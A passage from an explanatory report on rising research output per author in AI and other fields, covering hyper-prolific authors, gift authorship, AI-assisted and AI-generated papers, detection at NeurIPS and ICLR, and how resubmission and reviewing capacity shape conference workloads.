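The rise seems fairly recent. In Blackburn and colleagues' data, the publication lists of even the most productive authors grew by less than 2% a year from 1990 to 2012. Marcos André Gonçalves, one of Moreira's co-authors, dates a sudden increase to 2016 and 2017. Other sciences have seen a rise too. Times Higher Education's *Do we really need to worry about hyper-prolific authors?* cites a study that found 2,517 authors with at least 40 papers in 2019 and 4,189 in 2023, a 66% increase, while the number of publications grew by 15%.

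### Why a larger field has more of them

Suppose 1% of a conference's 10,000 authors have five or more papers. If the conference grows to 20,000 authors who publish at the same rate, the number of prolific authors doubles from 100 to 200. The highest number of papers by one author is also likely to rise, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with unusually high output. Larger teams raise these numbers further, since each paper is credited to more people.

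Growth in the number of authors explains only part of Moreira's result. The number of authors in dblp roughly doubled over a similar period. That alone would have raised the number of prolific authors from 38 to about 80, but it rose to 540.

Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, compared mathematics preprints from the first eight months of 2025 and 2026. The number of authors with at least five submissions rose by 82%, and their share of all authors rose from 2.45% to 3.80%. If that share had stayed the same, growth in the total number of authors would have raised the number by only about 17%.

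Contaldi (2026) found a steeper rise when counting mathematicians with more than five papers in one month. There were three in September 2025 and 53 in September 2026, when there were twice as many papers in total. Contaldi also took random samples of the 2026 papers, each the size of the 2025 total, and found an average of only eight such mathematicians per sample.

This correction is probably too strong. Taking about half of the papers at random also roughly halves each person's paper count, so someone with ten papers would have about five in the sample and no longer count as prolific. The number of authors grew by 64%, which alone would have raised the number of prolific authors from three to about five. Most of the increase to 53 must have another cause, such as higher output or more cases of different people with the same name being counted as one.

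Field size probably isn't the whole explanation in AI either. Azad and Banu also report that prolific authors are a growing share of all authors at NeurIPS, CVPR and another computer vision conference, ICCV.

### How much of a conference they account for

Azad and Banu's claim that 1% of authors contributed to over half of the papers at CVPR 2023 is doubtful. *The Map of CVPR 2026* reports 5,010 papers and 20,671 authors at that year's conference. For 1% of those authors to be on half of the papers, they would need to average 12 papers each, with no two of them sharing a paper. Yet at CVPR 2025 the eighth most frequent name had only 12 papers. Unless CVPR 2023 was very different, Azad and Banu may have counted some papers with several prolific authors more than once.

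Prolific authors can also be named on half of the papers while producing far less than half of the output. The average CVPR 2026 paper had 6.3 authors, so if half of the papers had one prolific author each, these authors would account for about 8% of the conference's output under fractional counting.

If ICLR 2026 had the same ratio of authors to submissions as ICML 2026, it had about 60,000 authors, and at most 120 of them submitted more than 20 papers. If those 120 averaged 25 papers each, together they submitted at most 3,000 different papers.

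| How their papers are counted | Submissions | Share of ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Every paper with one of their names, if they share none | 3,000 | 15% |
| The same, if each paper has two of them | 1,500 | 8% |
| Fractional counting, with six authors per paper | 500 | 3% |

*An illustration, using ICLR's total of 19,525 submissions.*

The eight most frequent names at ICLR 2026 matter even less, with 132 papers between them, at most 2.5% of those accepted. Many of these papers would exist without the prolific author. If a professor stopped putting their name on students' work, most of the students would still submit it, and reviewers would have almost as much to read.

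### How the lists get so long

The simplest way to be on 20 papers is to lead a large research group and co-author every student's work. Proto (2021), a medical magazine, reports that cardiologists publish about ten times as many papers, on average, once they become directors. That figure doesn't measure how much they contribute to each paper. ICLR's chairs note that junior members of large groups do not always control whether the group's head expects to be a co-author.

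The blog post on dblp offers some indirect evidence about senior researchers. It measures the average time since the first paper of the 100 most prolific authors each year. Since about 2018 this average has risen much faster than before, which the post attributes to senior people adding their names to papers more freely. But larger research groups would have the same effect, as would records that merge an older researcher with a younger one of the same name.

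Other long lists come from many small collaborations. Someone who spends a few days advising each of 30 projects may be a co-author on all of them. Particle physics is the extreme case, because its large collaborations list every member as an author. *The scientists who publish a paper every five days* (Ioannidis, Klavans and Boyack, 2018) found that 86% of the authors who published at that rate were physicists, and excluded them from further study. Some of the computer scientists whom Moreira and colleagues considered anomalous had almost 1,000 co-authors. They had also doubled or tripled their output within two to five years, or published much of it in a few journals. Moreira and colleagues stress that none of this proves misconduct.

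#### Gift authorship

Gift authorship means listing someone as an author of a paper they did not contribute to. Whole counting encourages it, because the extra author gets credit for a full paper and the others lose no credit. Two researchers who add each other to all their papers can both double their publication counts.

Conference rules can make gift authorships more valuable. ICLR 2027 allows new authors only one submission without a co-author who is qualified to review, so a newcomer with several papers needs a qualified co-author on all but one. ICLR's chairs acknowledge that this gives qualified reviewers a reason to offer gift authorships, and have asked people to report such offers.

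Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, shows how a quota could have the same effect. Suppose a conference allows each person two papers, but charges each author of a five-author paper only a fifth of a paper. A researcher who adds four names to everything can then submit ten papers instead of two. To estimate what this is worth, Shah uses a formula that matches surveys of how researchers assign credit. In a paper with *n* authors, the author ranked *i* receives

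(1/*i*) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*).

The lead author of a five-author paper gets 44% of the credit, even if the other four did nothing. Leading ten such papers therefore earns as much credit as writing 4.4 solo papers.

#### Mentoring programmes that charge students

In December 2025 *The Guardian* reported on Kevin Zhu, a recent computer science graduate who said he had published 113 AI papers that year. Zhu runs Algoverse, a company whose students pay $3,325 for a 12-week online course and are expected to submit work to AI conferences, according to Futurism. Many of these students are co-authors on Zhu's papers. Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that he could not even read 100 technical papers carefully in a year.

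Algoverse (2025) announced that NeurIPS had accepted 60 papers by 230 of its students that year, up from seven papers in 2024. Algoverse groups the papers under what appear to be the names of workshops, which are smaller meetings held alongside the main conference that choose their own papers. A workshop paper is usually less prestigious than a main-track paper, but researchers can list either under "NeurIPS" on a CV.

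Zhu has since defended the company in an online forum. He wrote that tuition pays for mentoring, advice and computing power, and that the course helps students who cannot get into a university laboratory. He called *The Guardian*'s account misleading and said that Algoverse's papers had to meet the same standard as everyone else's. He also described the papers as a "rounding error" in the growth of submissions. That is fair for the field as a whole, since 113 papers are less than 0.1% of the computer science preprints posted in 2025, but they could still be a noticeable share of the papers at a small workshop. In his reply, Zhu did not explain what he contributes to each paper, which was Farid's concern.

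#### Automated production

The clearest recent example of automated production comes from outside AI research. By late August 2026, an account on the preprint site SSRN had posted 258 working papers that year under the name of Nicholas Polson, a professor of econometrics and statistics at the University of Chicago. It posted 104 of them in August, according to *1个月写104篇论文，这位终身教授的产出速度吓到同行* (李 and 安, 2026). The economist Jeremy Horpedahl, who counted the papers for the blog Economist Writing Every Day in *Nicholas Polson Has Written Over 200 Academic Papers in 2026 (so far)*, writes that most academics might aim to finish two or three a year. SSRN later removed 257 of the papers and froze the account, according to *이게 가능해?… 9개월 동안 논문 200편 작성한 교수* (김, 2026).

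Vadim Sokolov, a co-author on more than 100 of the papers, confirmed the use of AI but rejected the label "fake papers". He said that many began as older ideas, notes, derivations or drafts, and that the amount of AI work varied. He accepted that some papers might contain errors and that the authors should have disclosed heavy use of AI. Polson had not commented by the end of September.

Few people who use AI in their research publish this much. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) identified 2,764 authors of mathematics papers that made substantive use of AI. About 95% of them had only one or two such papers, and the most prolific had 20.

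### Telling the routes apart

An author's position on each paper is the easiest evidence to collect. A person who is first author on 20 papers in a year either works very fast or has a lot of help from software or other people. Someone who is last author on 20 papers, each with a different student as first author, probably leads a large group. Middle positions are more typical of small collaborations, but gift authors can appear there too.

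Author position also affects how impressive a long list should seem. Someone listed last of six authors on 20 papers is credited with 20 papers by whole counting, 3.3 by fractional counting and 1.4 by Shah's formula. Under that formula, the first author on just four of those papers would get more credit. However, the formula can undervalue the heads of AI research groups, who are often listed last but may have contributed more than the people in the middle.

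Contribution statements, in which authors describe who did what, could separate a supervisor who designed the experiments from one who only provided the money. They depend on honesty, but prolific authors can be frank about their roles. In a survey reported by Proto, 70% of them said they had made only minor contributions to at least a quarter of their papers, and about one in ten said they had not approved the final version of most of their papers. Authors may be less open in a signed statement, because admitting to a minor role could reduce the credit they receive.

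Drafts, code histories and meeting notes could show whether a co-author took part before submission, and whether a person or a program wrote most of the text. Because these records are made during the work, they would be harder to invent afterwards. Data on group size would also help. If an author's number of papers triples in a year while their group stays the same size, investigators would have more reason to look for automation, gift authorship or a database error.

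## How AI writing and research tools change output per person

How much AI tools raise output per researcher depends on which parts of the work get faster and which take as long as before.

Suppose a paper takes its author 40 days: 10 to write, 20 for code and experiments, and 10 to check the results, text and references. A tool that halves the writing time cuts the total to 35 days, which allows 14% more papers a year. If another tool also halves the time for code and experiments, the total drops to 25 days, which allows 60% more papers than with neither tool. Software that did all the writing, coding and experiments instantly would still leave 10 days of checking, so output could at most quadruple unless the author checked less.

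| Use of AI | What gets cheaper | What still takes people's time |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing prose | Drafting and correcting English | Doing the research, and making sure the new wording has not changed the meaning |
| Speeding up code and experiments | Programming, cleaning data, statistics | Choosing what to test, and confirming that the code does what the paper describes |
| Generating whole papers | Almost everything before submission | Checking every result, argument and reference |

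### Polished prose

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known estimate of how much these tools raise output. It uses preprints from January 2018 to June 2024: 1.2 million from arXiv, 221,000 from the biology site bioRxiv, and 676,000 from SSRN, which mainly covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. It leaves out the core AI fields so that the boom in AI research does not distort the results.

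To find out who used AI, Kusumegi and colleagues counted how often each word appeared in abstracts from before 2023. They then had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rewrite those abstracts, and counted again. They used the differences to estimate how much of a later abstract came from a language model. They treated an author as an adopter from the month of the author's first paper with an estimate above a set threshold. They then compared adopters' output before and after that month with the output of similar researchers who had no such paper.

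Adoption of AI tools was associated with a 36.2% rise in output on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. The increase was largest for researchers who probably write in a second language, which the team guessed from names and institutions. Researchers with Asian names at institutions in Asia posted 43.0% more papers on arXiv and almost 90% more on the other two sites. For those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the rise ranged from 23.7% on arXiv to 46.2% on SSRN. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from faster writing, since help with code would probably have benefited both groups about equally.

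By making prose easier to produce, AI tools have also made good writing a less reliable sign of good research. The same team scored the complexity of each abstract by the length of its sentences and words. Among papers with no sign of AI use, those with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 followed the same pattern.

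Neither measure is a direct test of quality. Reviewers may have marked a paper down just because they suspected a model had written it. But if prose no longer helps reviewers spot weak work, they have to examine the methods more closely, which takes longer. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that reviewers will instead rely on the authors' reputations and institutions.

### A dispute about timing

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) argue in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that this method would show a rise in output even if AI had no effect. A researcher who posts more papers in a month has more chances to be flagged by the detector, so the date of "adoption" depends on output.

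Suppose that a researcher has quiet months with one paper and busy months with three, in random order, and never becomes more productive. A useless detector flags each paper at random with a 20% chance. Over 200 months, half of them quiet and half busy, the expected result is:

| | Quiet months | Busy months | Average papers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All months | 100 | 100 | 2.00 |
| Months with no flagged paper | 80 | 51 | 1.78 |
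| Months with at least one flagged paper | 20 | 49 | 2.42 |

The month before the first flagged paper has no flagged papers by definition, so it tends to be quiet, averaging 1.78 papers. The months after the first flagged paper are ordinary and average 2, so comparing the two gives an apparent gain of 12%, although nothing has changed. The month of the first flagged paper tends to be unusually busy. The original study's main graph leaves that month out, and Renault and colleagues found a sharp jump there when they put it back.

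The size of the error depends on how often the detector flags papers. If monthly output follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, and the detector flags a share *p* of papers, the apparent gain is

1/(1 − *p*) − 1.

That is 11% when *p* is 10% and 43% when *p* is 30%. Renault and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations of 100,000 researchers whose average output never changed. A standard statistical test wrongly found a gain 99.8% of the time.

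They then rebuilt the original analysis from arXiv records and found a gain of about 43%. When they replaced the AI detector with random flags, the gain was 35% on average, and when they flagged abstracts that contained "data", "paper" or "find", it was 45%. Even when they applied the AI detector to papers from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed, they found a gain of 12%.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accept that the error is real but think it explains only part of the gain. Their detector flags 14.7% of papers at its usual threshold, and some of the comment's tests flagged papers at random at a higher rate. Output was still about 13% higher with the detector's flags than with random flags at the same rate. At a stricter threshold, which flags only the 5.4% of papers with the clearest signs of AI use, the difference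 was about 20%.

They also tried methods that avoid the problem. People with flagged papers in 2023 posted 17% to 25% more papers in early 2024 than in early 2022, depending on the threshold. This comparison has no control group, so it includes any general rise in output. When they compared adopters with a group that included future adopters, whose results contain the same error, the gain was about 7%. They call this a lower bound, which is true only if the two groups' output would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

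The gain for adopters therefore looks smaller than the original 36% on arXiv, and AI may not have caused all of it. Kusumegi and colleagues make no causal claim. A researcher who wins a large grant, for example, may start using AI and publish more at the same time. The detector also cannot identify which co-author used AI, so a researcher who joins more projects will have more papers and a higher chance that at least one is flagged.

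A gain of 7% to 25% would explain only part of the 41% rise that Li and colleagues found among continuing authors in computer science, even if all of them had adopted AI. But the two studies cover different fields and years, and Kusumegi and colleagues' data end in June 2024. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can now also write code and run experiments, so later gains could be much larger.

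### Faster code and the return of solo authors

AI tools can write code and analyse data, which researchers used to share with co-authors. In *Return of the solo author*, Matsui (2026) looked for signs of this in OpenAlex, an open database of over 300 million works. The share of papers with a single author had been falling for decades. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the decline slowed, stopped or reversed in most fields.

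In computer science, the yearly trend shifted upwards by about 1.7 percentage points, so a share that had been falling by one point a year would now be rising by 0.7 points. The trend barely changed in chemistry and physics, where co-authors often run laboratories and instruments that software cannot replace.

The shift was at least as strong among people who had never published alone, so new researchers do not explain it. Researchers who published alone stayed close to their earlier subjects but covered a range of topics 23% narrower than those who published jointly. Their work also became slightly more computational. This fits the idea that they now use software for tasks their co-authors once did.

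The timing is less clear, because most papers published in early 2023 were written before ChatGPT was available. In journals and conferences that the database covered throughout, the decline in solo papers slowed sharply but did not reverse. The change was largest in preprints, where it could partly reflect a surge in hasty solo papers. Matsui did not measure the papers' quality.

Replacing co-authors with software can also lower output per researcher under whole counting, even if the total number of papers stays the same. Four researchers who write four papers a year together have four each under whole counting and one each under fractional counting. If each of them instead writes one paper alone with software, their whole count falls from four to one, while their fractional count stays at one. A hiring committee that counted whole papers would think they had become much less productive.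 AI research as a whole had not shifted this way by 2025, when its average team was still growing.

Code written faster with AI still needs checking. *AI当“科研搭子”，你真的放心吗？* (*Guangming Daily*, 2026) describes a system that Zhu Chen, an economist at China Agricultural University, built from several AI agents. In 14 runs it proposed 79 research questions, and 87% of them met basic conditions, such as using variables that were in the data. At the end of each study, the system provides its full code so that a researcher can rerun the analysis on the original data, a step Zhu considers essential. Rerunning the code can confirm that it produces the reported numbers, but someone still has to judge whether the method suits the question.

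### Generated text and invented references

Some authors let a model write most of the paper. NeurIPS checked for this in its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. The track's rules required people to write them substantially themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The chairs ran the submissions through Pangram, a commercial AI detector that judges text in passages of about 300 words. According to NeurIPS (2026), Pangram flagged every passage in 273 of 969 submissions, or 28.2%, compared with 8.2% the year before.

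The chairs switched to passages of about 100 words for their decisions, to reduce false alarms. They rejected 178 submissions and, for another 123, asked the authors for evidence, such as a version history, that the ideas were their own and that they had checked the text. The chairs applied a lower threshold to people who had submitted several solo papers.

Machine Heart's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* describes objections to relying on Pangram, an AI detector whose workings are secret. Pangram seems to recognise purely human writing. It flagged less than half of the text in each of 159 papers from a 2022 conference on similar subjects. Papers that people wrote and then polished or translated with AI are harder to classify. NeurIPS tested only ten short samples of such writing and got no false alarms, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as one in four.

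Fully generated papers seem to be rarer where authors have to report experiments or data. In a sample of 2026 submissions to the NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets, Pangram flagged every passage in only 2.1% of papers, but it flagged at least half the text in 43.7%, up from 5.6% in 2025.

Invented references are easier to prove than generated text, because anyone can check whether a reference exists. For its 2026 conference, ICLR used software to check every submission's references against databases and the web. The software raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so an area chair and then the program chairs checked the flagged references. At least three people looked at each flagged paper, although a model can invent a reference in seconds. ICLR turned away 779 submissions without a decision on their merits, but does not report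 how many had invented references.

Many such references get past reviewers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, about 1% of the total, contained fabricated citations. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found fabricated citations in nearly 300 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. The problem is smaller but also growing in computing education, where *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 fabricated citations at one conference in 2025 and 17 a year later.

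An invented reference shows that the authors failed to check that entry, but it does not prove that a model wrote the rest of the paper. Some arXiv papers contained a more obvious sign of AI use, a model's leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026).

It is also unclear how AI affects the real references in a paper. Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI adopters were 11.9% more likely to cite books and cited slightly newer work, which suggests that AI helps people find a wider range of sources. But one of them explains in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that they analysed only citations they could confirm as real.

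AI also makes it easier to submit the same research more than once. ICLR reported possible cases of authors submitting several slightly different versions of one paper without disclosing it. Each version adds to the number of submissions and needs its own reviewers.

### Systems that produce whole papers

The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI and its academic partners, proposes ideas, writes code, runs experiments and writes up the results. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the system's papers passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference. The team had submitted three papers without editing them. The successful one received scores of 6, 7 and 6, according to Sakana AI. The workshop accepts 70% of submissions, and none of the three papers met the standard of the main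 conference.

That test took place in 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since then. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *AI Scientist (Sakana)*, the team found that more capable underlying models produce better papers. The same system should therefore do better with a newer model.

Automatic checking is also imperfect. An early version of the system's own reviewer was right about 69% of the time, averaged over good and bad papers, compared with 50% for guessing. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which evaluates automated research, concludes that an AI reviewer is not reliable on its own and that more computing power would not remove the main obstacles.

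Whole papers are easiest to automate when the data already exist and every study has the same form. *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* describes a search through more than 30,000 possible predictors of stock returns, of which 95 passed strict tests. Language models then wrote hundreds of complete papers from these 95 results.

A team at the University of Zurich has published more than 200 AI-generated economics papers. An economist who looked through nearly all of them told *Guangming Daily* that very few of the topics were worth pursuing. The economist said most papers were at the level of a new graduate student, and that the usual checks on the results were often missing or superficial. This is one person's opinion, and the economist knew that AI had written the papers.

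Economist Writing Every Day gives 27, 32 and 58 pages as typical lengths for the papers posted under Nicholas Polson's name. At the average of 39 pages, the 104 papers posted in the first 26 days of August 2026 would come to over 150 pages a day, which is more than one person has time to read. Even if some began as older drafts, it is hard to see how anyone could have checked them all carefully.

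Research will still need human judgement even if better models make fewer mistakes. *No. 028* (Torres, 2026) reports a warning that the next mathematics paper mills (businesses that produce papers for sale) will turn out correct proofs in bulk. Software may be able to verify those proofs, but readers will have to work out which ones matter.

### Growth beyond AI conferences

Submissions are rising quickly at journals too. Josh Dahl, who runs the submission system ScholarOne, reports in *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) that journals using it received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with 17% growth the previous year. Submissions grew by 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 in the earlier quarter, and by 20% at those that had received more than 1,500.

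Small journals may attract hasty AI-assisted papers because they have fewer staff to screen submissions. Part of the difference could also be a statistical effect like the one in the dispute over adoption dates. Journals chosen for having few submissions in one quarter will include some that were unusually quiet that quarter, and their submissions would probably have risen anyway.

Between 2022 and 2025, the number of papers that editors rejected without review rose by 72%, while the total number of decisions rose by 43%. Either more of the submissions were weak or busy editors had become stricter. As Dahl points out, the data do not show how much of the growth comes from AI. They also do not include the number of authors or separate resubmissions from new submissions.

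arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, writes that preprint sites are seeing a sharp rise in submissions per author. Before AI, she explains, there was a practical limit to how fast one person could write papers. If she is right, the pattern has changed since 2025, when more authors still accounted for nearly all the growth in computer science preprints. However, her post gives only total submissions, with no figures per author.

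Submissions to arXiv's main AI category grew more than sixfold in those two years, according to 闻 (2026). arXiv has also complained about "thin" papers with little content and about salami slicing. Both raise output per researcher without adding much research.

So far, the extra papers do not seem to have changed the content of science much. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, looking at their vocabulary, the variety of their topics and the links between them, and found only limited effects on science as a whole. These measures do not track the number of papers, so the result is compatible with a large rise in output.

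### What output per researcher now measures

Output per researcher divides output by the number of people, however much of the work software does. As software does more, a rise in the figure becomes weaker evidence that researchers are under pressure or overworked.

Avasthi (2026) argues that AI-assisted work is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. On this view, someone who uses AI to finish four studies in the time one used to take is four times as productive. That is reasonable if the person does judge the results, but a list of publications doesn't show how much time its author spent checking each paper.

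A few authors now explain how they divided the work with AI tools. Matsui, the only author of a paper on solo authors, used two Claude models to help with the code and text, and reports checking everything they produced. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) gives more detail, listing the models used by role. An AI agent typed many of the figures into the text, and the only check on those was a read-through. Each of these counts as one paper, the same as a paper written without AI.

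AI can also distort the count of researchers. *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) reports that AI-invented researchers with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen are appearing in the academic record. If a database counts them as real authors, output per author will look lower than it is.

Records of working hours could show whether researchers produce more because they work harder or because their tools are better, if the records listed checking time separately. If a researcher's output doubles while total hours and checking time per paper stay the same, the tools have saved them work. If checking time per paper falls towards zero, they have probably left the checking to reviewers and readers.

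## How rejection, resubmission and reviewing capacity set a limit

Reviewers have to read a paper again each time its authors resubmit it, so their workload depends on the number of resubmissions as well as the number of new papers.

### Why submissions outnumber new papers

Let *N* be the number of new papers that authors finish for each round of conferences, *a* the share of submissions that conferences accept, and *r* the share of rejected papers that authors send to the next round. If *x* papers are under review, conferences reject (1 − *a*)*x* of them, and *r*(1 − *a*)*x* come back along with *N* new ones. The number under review stops changing when *x* = *N* + *r*(1 − *a*)*x*, which gives

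*x* = *N* / (1 − *r*(1 − *a*)).

If authors submit 10,000 new papers each round and resubmit every rejected paper, and conferences accept 25% of submissions, conferences receive 10,000 submissions in the first round, 17,500 in the second and 23,125 in the third. Submissions per round eventually level off at 40,000.

| Share of rejected papers resubmitted | Acceptance rate | Submissions per round | Accepted per round |
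|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 50% | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 80% | 25% | 25,000 | 6,250 |
| 80% | 50% | 16,667 | 8,333 |

*Steady numbers for 10,000 new papers per round.*

David Martínez-Rubio and Sebastian Pokutta (2025) explain in a blog post, *Queueing to publish in AI (and CS)*, that if researchers resubmit every rejected paper until it is accepted, conferences end up accepting 10,000 papers a round at either acceptance rate. The lower rate only doubles the reviewing. If researchers resubmit only 80% of rejected papers, a low acceptance rate does keep some papers out for good, but reviewers still have 50% more to read than at the higher rate.

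The value of that extra work depends on which papers drop out. Martínez-Rubio and Pokutta also simulated 5,000 new papers a round, of which 15% were great, 70% average and 15% bad, with authors giving up after six rejections. Cutting the acceptance rate from 35% to 20% raised the share of papers that never got in from about 60% to 77% for bad papers and from about 4% to 24% for average ones. The stricter rate kept out roughly 130 more bad papers and 700 more average ones per round, and required 46% more reviewing. Martínez-Rubio and Pokutta call this a toy model and are unsure whether its conclusions hold for real conferences.

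Resubmission makes the number of submissions much larger than the number of new papers, but it does not by itself make submissions grow by a higher percentage. If 25% of submissions are accepted and 80% of rejected papers are resubmitted, each new paper is submitted an average of 2.5 times, so 10% more new papers eventually lead to 10% more submissions. Submissions grow faster than new papers only while the acceptance rate is falling or authors are resubmitting a larger share of their rejected papers. AI tools could encourage resubmission by making it quicker to revise a paper.

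A falling acceptance rate explains little of the recent surge at ICLR. If every conference had cut its rate from 32% to 27.4%, as ICLR did between 2025 and 2026, submissions would eventually have risen by about 9% with *r* unchanged. But ICLR reviewed 115% more papers the following year.

The formula also treats *N* as fixed, although authors may write and submit more weak papers if conferences become easier to get into. In the table, raising the acceptance rate from 25% to 50% cuts submissions from 25,000 to 16,667 when *r* is 80%. If the easier standard also attracted 5,000 more new papers a round, submissions would return to 25,000. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) models authors who choose between a prestigious conference and a venue that is sure to accept their paper. In some versions of the model, stricter reviewing leads to a higher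 acceptance rate, because authors with weak papers stop submitting them to the conference.

### How many rejected papers come back

Nobody knows *r* precisely, because most conferences keep rejected submissions private. ICLR publishes its rejected submissions, and *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) looked for later versions of 24,900 of them. Only 28.8% turned up later on arXiv or in an indexed journal or conference, including 280 that ICLR accepted in a later year.

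This does not mean that authors resubmitted only 28.8% of them, since many papers may have been rejected again and then dropped. If authors resubmit a share *r* after every rejection, the share of rejected papers that conferences eventually accept is

*ra* / (1 − *r*(1 − *a*)).

At an acceptance rate of 25%, this is 28.8% when *r* is about 62%. With 10,000 new papers a round, conferences would then receive about 18,700 submissions, compared with 40,000 if nobody gave up.

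The true value of *r* could be higher than 62%, because authors often change a paper's title before resubmitting it, which makes the new version harder to find, and because recently rejected papers have had little time to reappear. It could be lower if many of the papers that reappeared were only posted on arXiv.

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) searched for resubmissions of 1,857 ICLR papers that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns and that were later rejected or withdrawn. The team read the likely matches by hand and confirmed that 446 of the papers (24%) had been resubmitted. In 217 of these, the authors had made no visible change in response to the concern, and in another 153 they had mainly changed how they presented it. They may have improved the papers in other ways, but new reviewers faced many of the same ethical problems.

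ICLR's records may also be unrepresentative, because some authors avoid conferences that publish rejected papers. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), a survey of machine learning researchers, found that 28.4% sometimes did so. More than half of them cited the risk that later reviewers would find the rejection and mark the paper down. Another common reason was that the paper did not feel finished, so public records probably save reviewers some work by discouraging premature submissions.

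### Why another attempt can succeed

Authors have good reason to resubmit even an unchanged paper, because two groups of reviewers often reach different decisions about it. NeurIPS has tested this twice by sending a random tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares the results for 2014 and 2021.

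| | 2014 | 2021 | 2021, if committees had decided at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 | – |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% | 22.7% |

If NeurIPS had repeated its review process with other reviewers, half of the accepted papers would have been different. Still, when two committees reviewed the same papers in 2021, 11% were accepted by both, about twice the 5% expected from random decisions.

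The 2021 figure of 14.9% counts a paper as rejected if its authors withdrew it after seeing the reviews. When one committee rejected a paper that was not withdrawn, the other accepted it 18% of the time. That is far above the 2% chance of acceptance that made another attempt worthwhile for the hypothetical author who needed only two days to resubmit. Three more attempts would give a rejected paper at most a 45% chance of acceptance, and probably less, since papers with several rejections are weaker on average.

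Authors seem less likely to withdraw a paper when they know it has a second chance. Just before releasing the first reviews, NeurIPS told authors in the 2021 experiment that two committees were reviewing their papers. Authors outside the experiment withdrew their papers 45% more often than those in it. Authors also tend to overestimate their chances. In a survey at the same conference, the median author predicted a 70% chance of acceptance, while the conference accepted about 26% of papers.

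According to *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025), one of ICLR's best papers of 2025 had been rejected by NeurIPS a few months earlier, and its senior author said the key contributions had not changed significantly.

Accepting fewer papers would make decisions less consistent. If NeurIPS had accepted only the roughly 3% of papers that its committees chose for talks and special mention in 2021, each committee would have rejected 89% of the other's choices. The actual share was 51%, and it would have fallen to 43% if the conference had accepted about a third of submissions, including borderline papers that the committees rejected. Some of this difference arises because committees that accept more papers are more likely to choose the same ones by chance.

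Zhang and colleagues show how inconsistent reviews add to the workload. In their model, very good papers are accepted quickly and researchers do not submit poor ones, so most resubmissions are borderline papers. Noisier reviews, more prestigious conferences and more patient authors all increase the number of reviews needed to reach the same standard. Making each review more accurate often helps a great deal, but asking for more than three reviews per paper rarely does.

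### Whether decisions have become less consistent

Between the two NeurIPS experiments, submissions grew more than fivefold and consistency stayed about the same. Arbuzov and colleagues have newer evidence from ICLR. They had no second committee to compare with, so they used the spread of reviewers' first scores to simulate accepting the top 32% of papers by average score, then repeating the process with new reviewers. The share of accepted papers that would have been accepted again fell from 56% in 2023 to 47% in 2027. If reviewers had scored at random, it would have been 32%.

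Careless reviewing does not seem to explain the decline up to 2025, because reviewers were about as divided on any one paper as in 2023. Fewer papers stood out, however. The share of clear-accept ratings fell from 12.0% to 7.8%, and more papers clustered around the borderline, where a small difference of opinion decides the outcome. The drop from 2026 to 2027 came mostly from changes in how ICLR collected scores. It replaced a six-level scale with a four-level one, and each paper had about three reviews instead of nearly four.

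These figures use the scores reviewers gave before authors replied. Final scores up to 2025 show no clear trend in consistency, but Arbuzov and colleagues think reviewers may be moving towards each other's scores without judging the papers more accurately. Only another experiment with two committees could settle this. Their percentages can't be compared directly with those from NeurIPS, which come from actual decisions at a lower acceptance rate.

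Overload could create a vicious circle in which tired reviewers make more mistakes, authors resubmit more papers and reviewers become even busier. Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026), in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, assume that reviewers make more errors as their burden grows, and show that accepted papers then get worse as the system expands. There is no good evidence for this assumption in AI, where reviewers' disagreement over individual papers did not increase at ICLR between 2023 and 2025. Arbuzov and colleagues also say they cannot prove that such a circle exists.

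### Whether more authors bring more reviewers

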